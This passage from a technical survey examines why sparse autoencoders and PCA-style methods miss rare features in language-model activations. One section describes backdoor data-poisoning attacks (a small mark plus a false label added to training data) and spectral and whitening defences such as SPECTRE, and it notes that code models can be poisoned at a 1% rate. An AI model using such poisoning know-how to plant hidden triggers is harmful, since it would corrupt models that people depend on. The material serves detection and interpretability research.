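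Larger dictionaries add rarer concepts, as the allocation model predicts, but the result doesn't show whether they also tile common features. Without tiling, the model predicts that the lowest frequency reached falls as N^−(1+α). With runaway tiling, it falls as N^−(1+β), because the dictionary adds fewer new features but their frequencies fall more steeply with rank. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of live latents grew about twelvefold and the frequency threshold fell about twelvefold. Without tiling, this fits an α near 0, which is roughly Zipf's law, where the i-th most common word is about 1/i as frequent as the most common one. An α of 0.5 would have lowered the threshold about 40-fold. The result fits tiling with a β near 0 equally well.

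Individual latents don't settle this either. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest, a pattern Bricken and colleagues had earlier called feature splitting. But the two larger dictionaries also contained latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest, so at least some of the extra latents represented concepts new to the dictionary.

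A concept may be missing from a dictionary because it was rare in the SAE's training data or because the model represents it only weakly. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one dataset was also rare in the other. The model may have represented it weakly, as Lampinen and colleagues found for rarer features in small networks. Separating the two explanations would require changing a concept's frequency in one dataset but not the other.

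A reconstruction can also contain information about a feature that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A researcher with labelled examples could detect the combination, but someone inspecting one latent at a time could miss it, as with PCA components.

Newer dictionaries haven't clearly extended these results. He and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The millions of latents in their paper's title are the total across separate dictionaries for many layers and parts of the model. They tested reconstruction and used selected latents to make the model refuse requests, but these tests don't show how coverage depends on a concept's frequency. If the relation from Claude 3 Sonnet carried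 over, a dictionary with 65,000 latents would have an even chance of representing a concept that occurs about once in 65,000 tokens. That is more than a hundred times the threshold frequency for Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary.

He and colleagues also trained their SAEs on educational web text, while the Qwen3 models they studied are tuned to follow instructions. A feature that matters mainly in conversations could be common when people use the models but rare in the SAEs' training data.

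Training on more text helps only if each latent gets enough examples of its feature. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary number of tokens to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens their SAEs needed to converge grew more slowly, as about the 0.65 power of the number of latents for GPT-4. At that rate, a dictionary ten times larger trains on only about 4.5 times as many tokens, so each latent gets fewer than half as many examples on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because eventually a latent would have almost no training examples.

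### Dead latents

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but only 12 million were live. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Once a latent stops activating, it usually gets no gradient from the loss, so ordinary training can't improve it.

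A concept that occurs once in 25 million tokens probably has no latent, because its frequency is below the threshold for 12 million live latents. It would probably have had one if all 34 million latents had been live and the same relation had held. A rarely mentioned chemical element could be missed this way. The calculation assumes that revived latents would learn new concepts, which isn't guaranteed.

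The test for dead latents can also fail on rare features. A working latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. Some latents that researchers count as dead, and might reset, could therefore represent the rarest features in the dictionary.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents on the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

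Many latents die when the activations vary mostly along a limited set of directions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of directions in use by computing the effective rank. It equals the number of dimensions if the standard deviation is the same in every direction, and it is lower if a few directions dominate. They compared the outputs of attention modules with the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The table shows their results for SAEs with 32,768 latents, about 64 of them active on each token.

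| Layer | Effective rank, attention | Dead latents, attention | Effective rank, residual stream | Dead latents, residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

A likely reason is that training starts from random directions. These have components in all 4,096 dimensions, including many in which attention outputs hardly vary, so some latents are poorly placed from the start. Wang and colleagues therefore started every latent within the space spanned by the activations' first 768 principal components. They also changed the optimiser to update a latent only when it is active. In an SAE with a million latents, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. Wang and colleagues still consider it unresolved whether low effective rank causes dead latents.

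Initializing an SAE from the leading principal components could give it PCA's bias against low-variance directions. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing SAEs trained with and without this initialization. In both, no live latent had a cosine of 0.15 or more with the space of low-variance directions, and the reconstruction errors within that space were almost equal. The initialization did no visible harm, but the comparison could not show a loss of latents in that space because the ordinary SAE had none there.

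Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why there are no latents in those directions. Features there may be too small in magnitude for an SAE to learn, or those directions may contain only small parts of features that lie mostly elsewhere. If the first explanation is right, an SAE trained on attention outputs misses many of the same weak features as a truncated PCA.

Reviving a dead latent doesn't necessarily add a new feature to the dictionary. In very large dictionaries, the extra loss term used by Gao and colleagues left fewer dead latents than the new starting point alone but gave worse reconstruction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the revived latents contributed little. The number of live latents may therefore overstate how many features a dictionary has learned.

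### Feature absorption

Even a live latent with a clear meaning can miss some of the cases it should detect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma 2 SAE that appeared to detect words starting with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short". A different latent activated on "short" and its variants, and also supplied the information that the word starts with S. The paper calls this feature absorption.

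Feature absorption happens when one feature is active only if another is. The word "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would have to activate both on that word. If the two features each have magnitude m and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty for using both latents is 2λm. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions can represent both features with an activation of 1.41m and a penalty of 1.41λm. The reconstruction is equally good, so the total loss is lower when the "short" latent contains both directions and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on that word.

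Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data made from four features in perpendicular directions. One feature was active on 25% of examples and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, without changing its overall frequency. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was active, and the rarer feature's latent represented the sum of the two. The latents for the two independent features were unaffected.

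To check that the same thing happened with "short", Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model favoured S as the word's first letter. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but it had no significant effect once they had taken out the part of the latent's direction that corresponded to starting with S. The latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a probe had learned for words starting with S. However, the latent activated on "short" about five times as strongly as the general latent normally would, which made up for the small overlap.

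Absorption leaves the rarer feature in the dictionary. It even makes a latent for that feature slightly more useful, because the latent also avoids the penalty on the general one. With λ = 1 and both magnitudes equal to 2, each firing reduces the loss by 3.2 instead of 2.25. But the general latent now misses a rare case of its own feature. "Short" is a small fraction of all words starting with S, so the general latent can look accurate on a random sample of words while missing every instance of "short".

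This matters for anyone who detects a broad property with a single latent, such as one of the deception-related latents that Templeton and colleagues found. A latent that performs well on typical examples might still fail to fire on an unusual form of deception that has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't eliminate it. No first-letter latent classified words as well as a linear probe trained on the same activations.

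## What reconstruction scores say about rare features

Researchers seldom check a sparse autoencoder one concept at a time. They usually compare its reconstructions with the original activations and report the explained variance, which is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0. Like variance ranking, this score averages over all tokens, so an SAE can lose any single rare feature and still score well.

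### What an average leaves out

In the running example, omitting the feature that fires on one token in 100,000 lowers the explained variance by only about one part in a million. But on the tokens where the feature fires, omitting it would raise the squared error of an SAE that otherwise explains 80% of the variance from about 819 to about 1,219.

An SAE can also lack many such features and still get a good score. A hundred thousand features as rare and strong as this one would add 400 to the layer's variance of about 4,097. On average, one of them would be active on each token. An SAE with no latent for any of them could still explain over 90% of the variance.

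Researchers also run the model on the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the next-token loss rises. This is better than measuring the distance between two vectors because it captures the effect on the output, but it is still an average over tokens. If a missing feature should have fired on one token in 100,000, and its absence raised the loss by 5 nats on those tokens, the average would rise by only 0.00005 nats. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan, identifies 50 influential latents in an SAE for GPT-2. Removing one of them raises the average loss by about 0.013 nats, 260 times as much.

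The loss is more sensitive to features with lasting effects. If losing the feature for a trigger phrase raised the loss by 5 nats on each of the next 100 tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.005 nats. This rise would appear only if the test text contained the phrase, and Delisle and Tan ranked latents on only about 33,000 tokens.

An SAE that drops a trigger feature could even lower the loss. If the model responds to the trigger phrase with strange output, removing the feature would make it better at predicting ordinary text after the phrase. Comparing the model's output with and without the SAE, instead of scoring it against the text, avoids this problem, but the result is still an average, which can hide rare features.

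### How one direction hides errors in the rest

Massive activations, the extreme values found on a few tokens, make explained variance even less informative. If the leading principal component holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share is

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where U₁ is the unexplained share of the variance along that component and U₂ is the unexplained share of all other variance. SAEs reconstruct the leading component almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to 0. The reported figure therefore understates U₂ by a factor of about 1/(1 − w).

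Delisle and Tan measured this on the middle layers of ten language models. They trained TopK SAEs on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with four latents per dimension and 64 active on each token. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the leading component unexplained. The table shows five of the models, and the factor for each one except Qwen comes from the formula.

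| Model | Variance along the leading component | Factor by which the score understates other error | Top 50 latents that recur in another training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | about 890 | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 33 | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 32 | 56% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 28 | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 3.3 | 90% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents that raise the loss most when set to zero had no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. These top latents often fail to recur because a TopK SAE can reconstruct the leading component in many ways. One latent can point along it, or several can point partly along it while their other parts cancel out. Both solutions give the same error, so each training run ends with a different set. Removing one latent from the set breaks the cancellation and harms the model's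 predictions.

Anyone looking for rare but important features at the top of such a ranking would mostly find by-products of training. The comparison also covered only latents that fired on more than about one token in 1,000, so it excluded rare ones.

To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan used a method they call bypass, which subtracts the leading component from each activation, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top latents that recurred rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Error outside the leading component also fell, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Part of the reason is that in three models, the standard SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents for the leading component whenever a token had a massive activation, which left almost none for the token's other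 features.

Bypassing massive activations makes the score a more accurate measure of how well common features are reconstructed, but it doesn't make the score sensitive to rare ones. If a massive activation held 99.9% of the variance in the running example, omitting the rare feature would change the score by one part in a billion. Bypassing the massive activation would raise that change only back to one part in a million.

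Published SAEs vary in how much the leading component distorts their scores. The median factor is between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers left out activations of extreme length during training. When Delisle and Tan also dropped the longest 0.8% of activations from their evaluation, Qwen Scope's factor fell to about 1.03.

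### A dense component beside the sparse one

Bypass gives one direction its own coefficient on every token. More broadly, a small dense component could represent whatever is active most of the time, leaving the rest to the sparse dictionary. SAEs already contain some dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these are artifacts of training. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, so the original ones reflected something in the activations.

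The densest latents mostly came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions along the same line in activation space. Some tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and one pair strongly affected how certain the model's predictions were. Others lay almost entirely along the leading principal components.

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained a 24-dimensional linear component alongside SAEs for the same model. The number of dense latents fell by up to 84%, and small sets of latents became better at detecting labelled concepts. They then removed different parts of the representation and measured the model's loss.

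| What they removed | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- |
| The 24-dimensional dense component | 7.5× |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8× |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the dense component | 2.9× |

The gap between the first two rows is surprising, because Deng and colleagues describe the two subspaces as geometrically almost identical. A loss 7.5 times the normal level also suggests that the model broke down altogether. If its normal loss was 2.5 nats, the loss rose to about 19, whereas guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would give 12.5. The model must have made confident wrong predictions, so the increase in loss is a poor measure of how much information the component held.

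A test of classifying exam questions by topic, using the MMLU benchmark, is easier to interpret. Removing the dense component reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related sparse latents made almost no difference.

A dense component might help rare features indirectly. In a TopK SAE, moving dense signals out of the dictionary frees some of the k active slots on each token, so the SAE could learn latents for weaker features. But the topics in this test are common, so whether rare features benefit is an open question.

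### The error that remains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct. The researchers ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 tokens. They fitted a linear regression on 150,000 of those tokens to predict the error vector from the original activation, then tested it on the rest. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A separate regression to predict the squared length of the error explained between 70% and 95% of its variance.

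The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for SAEs with the same number of active latents. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part consists mostly of dense structure and features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors that the SAE introduces.

To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both parts raised the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

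The trend with dictionary size fits the idea that rare features cause some of the linear error, since larger dictionaries learn rarer concepts. But Engels and colleagues assumed this in their explanation, by supposing that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features. Their sample would also contain only two or three firings of a feature as rare as the one in the running example, so no single such feature could have noticeably affected the results, although many together could.

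A rare feature that an SAE misses might not count as linear error. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the background activity along the feature's direction but not the feature itself. If the feature has a variance of 0.004 and the background has a variance of 1, the best linear fit predicts the error by multiplying the activation along that direction by about 0.004. When the feature fires and moves the activation by 20, the regression predicts an error of 0.08, so nearly all of the missing feature counts as nonlinear error.

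If the SAE reconstructed nothing along that direction, the error there would equal the activation, and the whole feature would count as linear. Engels and colleagues likewise note that the regression may recover only part of the missing features unless those features lie in a separate subspace from the learned ones.

They tested the method on artificial data. When they built activations from a real SAE's latents and added noise, their estimates of the two kinds of error correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed, even without noise, when they built the activations from 100,000 random directions instead. The split between the two kinds of error therefore isn't reliable enough to attribute a given share of the error to rare features.

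### Tests for rare features

A test of whether an SAE keeps rare features has to count features or their occurrences rather than measure variance. One way is to fix a list of concepts before looking at the dictionary, then report how many concepts at each frequency have a latent. Templeton and colleagues did this for chemical elements and London boroughs. The list has to come first because a researcher who browses a finished dictionary only sees the concepts it contains.

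Another way is to measure the error only on tokens where a known concept occurs. In the running example, losing the feature would raise the squared error on those tokens by about half. Comparing the activation with its reconstruction along the concept's direction would be more sensitive still, because losing the feature would shrink a displacement of 20 to almost nothing. Both measurements require labelled examples of the concept. Engels and colleagues measured errors on individual tokens and found that large SAEs mostly have high errors on the same tokens as small ones, but they didn't group the tokens by concept.

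With artificial activations, the researcher chooses the features and knows when each one fires. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100-dimensional activations, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents.

When every feature had a firing rate of 0.00625, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When the rates ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, it recovered only 43%, and the other three SAE types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so the score did not reflect that the TopK SAE had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

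The distribution of firing rates helps explain this. Korznikov and colleagues drew the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. If the TopK SAE missed the rarest 57% of features, it missed little more than 1% of the firings.

Rarity wasn't the only difficulty, because the other three types of SAE also failed when all features were equally common. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8, yet explained about 67% of the variance. The space was also unusually crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so 20 active features with a magnitude of 1 change the reading of another feature by about 0.45. In 4,096 dimensions, they would change it by about 0.07. The TopK result is better evidence that uneven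 frequency itself causes SAEs to miss features, because the number of features and the average number active stayed the same.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with realistic complications such as features that fire only when a broader one does. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored how well each latent detected its closest feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88 despite poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information that the SAEs missed.

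Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, picking each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less accurately. Selecting SAEs by explained variance would therefore have favoured a design that was worse at recovering features.

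Even this benchmark contains no very rare features, since its lowest base firing rate is one in 2,000, fifty times that of the running example. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used it with 16,384 latents, enough for one per feature, and reported F1 separately for the rarest quarter of features. The paper's own method, which adjusts for how rarely each feature fires, scored highest on that quarter and overall.

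Recovering planted features is weaker evidence about rare features when all the planted features are equally common. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that its training method recovered nearly all of 4,096 features, but each fired on about one sample in 1,400. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) isolates the effect of frequency better because it varies only how unequal the firing rates are, keeping the planted directions and the average number of active features fixed.

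A researcher could also plant a feature in real activations by adding a known direction on one token in 100,000 of the SAE's training data, then check whether the SAE learns a latent for it. This test would have a realistic background and a known right answer. The planted direction would play no part in the model's computation, but that wouldn't matter for testing what the SAE learns.

Unmodified activations have no known ground truth to check against, and the usual benchmarks are a weak substitute. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either their directions fixed at or near random values or their firing patterns fixed at random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones.

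| Score | Constrained SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to model behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some of these constraints were fairly loose, since directions could move until their cosine with the starting point fell to 0.8. Still, if limiting what an SAE can learn barely changes its scores, good scores are weak evidence that it has learned the right features, whether common or rare. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests such benchmarks on planted features and includes, as a control, an artificial SAE with the true directions and activations. According to Delisle and Tan, it found that several benchmark scores did not track how well SAEs recovered the true features.

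## Methods that give rare features more weight

### Choosing text where the feature is common

A feature's firing rate depends on the text we run the model on, so we can raise it by selecting text where the feature is more common. Suppose the rare feature in the running example (magnitude 20, firing on one token in 100,000) fires only in physics articles, which make up 1% of a corpus. Within those articles, it fires on one token in 1,000 and adds 0.4 to the variance instead of 0.004. PCA would begin to find it after about 26,000 tokens of physics, which we could extract from 2.6 million tokens of mixed text. Without the selection, PCA would need 256 million tokens of mixed text. An SAE latent for the feature would also reduce the average loss a hundred times as much on the physics articles as on the full corpus. Conditional POD uses the same effect by keeping only the snapshots around a burst.

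However, all the other physics features become a hundred times more common too. If 50,000 of them ranked above the rare feature before, they still do, and a dictionary with 20,000 latents would still miss it. Selection helps by freeing the latents that a general dictionary would use for cooking, law and other subjects.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) train what they call specialised SAEs. They start with a small seed of text from one domain, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training a general-purpose SAE on the results. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of web text, on which they trained an SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B. At the same number of active latents, this SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions on physics articles less than the reconstructions of an SAE trained further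 on the whole corpus.

Searching by matching words worked fairly well for text like the seed but poorly for physics questions written as instructions. Comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a vector, worked better on both. Muhamed and colleagues also tried choosing passages whose effect on the SAE's weights resembled the seed's, which helped slightly more.

These results measure average performance on physics text, so they don't show whether the specialised SAE learned latents for rare concepts. To test that, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent's direction promotes most, then checked how many of the rare tokens in physics articles appeared on any list. The specialised SAE covered a significantly higher proportion of them, and many were physics terms. This shows that the directions moved towards physics vocabulary, but not that a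 latent fires when a rare concept occurs, because every direction, even a random one, has ten tokens that it promotes most.

Their most striking result involves a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. They removed latents related to gender, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled worst. Accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs specialised on text similar to five example biographies. After they retrained the classifier, it rose to 89.0% and 89.5% respectively. Gender is a common feature of biographies, so this test is stronger evidence for the value of training on relevant text than for better coverage of rare features.

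*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* describes the method as a remedy for rare concepts, and *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) addresses the related problem of adapting an existing SAE to a new domain. Both approaches require the researcher to know which domain to look in and have text from it. Five examples may be enough to start a search, but someone who doesn't know what kind of text activates a feature has no examples to start with.

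### Tilting the loss

Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the SAE's loss combines the examples in a training batch. Ordinary training minimises their average loss. The tilted loss is

(1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N],

where L₁ to L_N are the losses on the N examples and t is the tilt. As t approaches 0, this becomes the average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Each example's influence on the weights is proportional to e^(tL), so the examples with the worst reconstructions count most.

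Suppose a batch contains 4,096 tokens, and the loss is 5 on one of them and 1 on each of the others. The table shows how quickly the weight on the high-loss token grows with the tilt.

| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight on the worst token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.001 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 42% |
| 5 | 3.34 | more than 99.9% |

Muhamed and colleagues first tried a tilt of a billion, which in practice trains on the worst example in each batch. On a tiny children's-story model, an SAE with 64 latents trained this way reconstructed rare tokens better than one trained on the average loss, but its average error was slightly higher. In the physics SAEs, increasing the tilt shifted coverage towards rare tokens, measured by the same lists of promoted tokens as before. They scaled each curve to end at 100%, so the result shows how coverage was split between rare and common tokens,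 but not whether total coverage increased.

The tilted loss doesn't require a list of rare concepts, but it gives more weight to large errors, whatever their cause. In the running example, losing the rare feature would raise the squared error on its tokens by 400, an increase of about half, so those tokens would get more weight. A feature of magnitude 2 would add only 4, far less than the ordinary variation between tokens, so tilting wouldn't help with a feature that is both rare and weak. A corrupted passage or a massive activation could have a larger error than either and get most of the weight without being important.

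Tilting also works only within a batch. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would be absent from about 24 in 25 batches of 4,096 tokens, and in those batches the tilt would give more weight to something else. Selecting text first makes the feature appear more often, so it makes sense to combine the two methods, as Muhamed and colleagues did. Their tilted SAEs tended to learn broader latents that covered more rare concepts but gave less precise control over any one of them. A rare concept might therefore be represented by a combination of latents instead of its own latent.

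### Measuring variance against the background

Uneven background variance can hide a rare feature from PCA even with unlimited data. The usual remedy is whitening, which rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Afterwards, the variance is 1 in every direction.

If the covariance matrix used for whitening includes the rare feature, whitening sets the variance to 1 in every direction, including the feature's, and PCA can no longer rank them. The matrix therefore has to describe only the background. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rare feature barely turned the leading component. If we whiten with the background's covariance instead, the background variances become equal, and the leading component points exactly along the feature, however little variance the feature adds.

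Whitening helps less when data is limited, because PCA would still need about 256 million tokens to find the feature in 4,096 dimensions. Whitening would also need a similarly precise estimate of the background covariance, from text without the feature.

Researchers have tested these ideas on backdoor attacks. An attacker adds images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, and a false label to a classifier's training data. The trained classifier assigns that label to any image with the mark but behaves normally on other images. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used plain PCA to find the added images. They added 250 or 500 such images to one class of a dataset with ten classes of 5,000 images each. For each class, they computed the leading principal component of the activations in a late layer and scored every image by its squared distance from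 the mean along that component. They then removed the images with the highest scores and retrained the classifier.

In the eight attacks in Tran and colleagues' main results, this removed all 250 poisoned images in four cases and left 7 to 57 in the other four. Before the removal, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to 74% to 99.8% of marked test images. After retraining, the rates were close to those of a classifier trained without poisoned data. PCA on the raw pixels didn't work, because the mark is tiny compared with the differences between images. The network had amplified the mark because it was enough on its own to predict the label.

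PCA succeeded here under favourable conditions. The 250 images were only 0.5% of the training data, but Tran and colleagues analysed each class separately, which raised the share to almost 5%. They also proved that the leading component separates the two groups if the squared distance between the group means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² bounds the variance within either group in any direction.

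| Poisoned share | Distance that guarantees separation |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 775σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so PCA may work at shorter distances. But since σ² must be at least as large as the variance in the noisiest direction, a single high-variance direction raises the required distance in every direction. Small shares of poisoned data are also realistic, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models of program code succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

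SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, adds whitening. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust method, which limits the influence of a small group of outliers, and uses these estimates to whiten all the activations. Its developers compared it with the PCA defence on the same image dataset. The PCA defence removed the backdoor completely when there were at least 512 poisoned images. With 64 to 256, when the attack could still work, it failed, discarded clean images and made the backdoor stronger. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images they tested.

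They found that the poisoned images often differed from the clean ones along a direction of low variance. This is direct evidence that variance ranking can miss a feature that controls a network's output, and that correcting for the background can reveal it. But 64 images are still 1.3% of a class, which is over a thousand times the firing rate in the running example.

SPECTRE also changes the score to handle attacks that use two different marks, each on half of the poisoned images, so that no single direction contains the whole signal. After whitening, it uses a version of the score introduced in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). That score counts a point's distance along every direction of unusually high variance and gives more weight to directions where the variance is more unusual.

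The weak step in SPECTRE is the robust covariance estimate. The number of samples needed to guarantee its accuracy grows as d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. For 4,096 dimensions and a poisoned share of 2.5%, that is about 27 billion samples, ignoring constants, while a class has 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore starts by keeping only the leading principal components, so the method that corrects variance ranking still depends on a truncated PCA. If it keeps too few components, it may discard the direction it is looking for, and if it keeps too many, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. Even for 50 components, the formula gives 4 million samples. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) points out a similar gap for robust estimates of the mean, since the guarantees for some standard methods assume far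 more samples than dimensions.

Later tests of SPECTRE gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack on training sets that had been compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean samples on one dataset but not on another, and on a third its accuracy never exceeded 50%. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, only for a simplified setting, that a defence built on SPECTRE prevents a model from learning a backdoor.

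### Looking for non-Gaussian directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) does not need a clean background. It assumes that each activation is a mixture of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian. It whitens the data, then looks for the rotation that makes the components as non-Gaussian as possible. Ordinary whitening is enough because it equalises the variances but preserves the shape of each distribution, including the extreme values that a rare feature produces.

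The earlier kurtosis calculation gives a rough rule for how much data ICA needs. In a sample of n tokens, a direction that points straight at a single noise token has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n. The rare feature's is about pm⁴, which is larger once n exceeds d²/(pm⁴). PCA needs d/(p²m⁴) tokens. ICA's requirement is pd times PCA's, so ICA needs less data only when the firing rate p is below 1/d, or about one in 4,096 here. The table compares the two requirements for a feature of magnitude 20 in equal noise.

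| Firing rate | Tokens for PCA | Tokens for ICA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 26,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2.6 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.00001 | 256 million | 11 million |
| 0.000001 | 26 billion | 105 million |

These figures are optimistic for ICA because they show when the feature's direction has a higher kurtosis than the spurious ones, but an algorithm still has to find that direction among many local peaks.

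ICA's sensitivity to outliers is hard to separate from its sensitivity to rare features. In a sample of 10 million, one corrupted token ten times as long as usual would give its own direction an excess kurtosis of about 17,000, compared with 1.6 for the rare feature. Practitioners often replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as log cosh. For a firing of strength 20, the fourth power is about 53,000 times its average for Gaussian noise, while log cosh is only about 50 times its average. This protects the analysis from corrupted tokens but also reduces the influence of the firings we want to find. From the activations alone, we can distinguish a rare feature from an outlier only if the feature fires repeatedly in the same direction.

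Standard ICA also finds at most one component per dimension, so it can't separate all the features if a model stores more features than it has dimensions. It assumes that features are independent, and whitening forces its components to be uncorrelated even if the features tend to occur together. Unlike selecting text, ICA requires no knowledge of the feature.

### Fitting each region separately

Activations tend to form clusters, and a feature that is rare overall may be common within one of them. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions with a mixture of factor analysers. For an activation x in region k, the model is

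x = μ_k + W_k z + noise,

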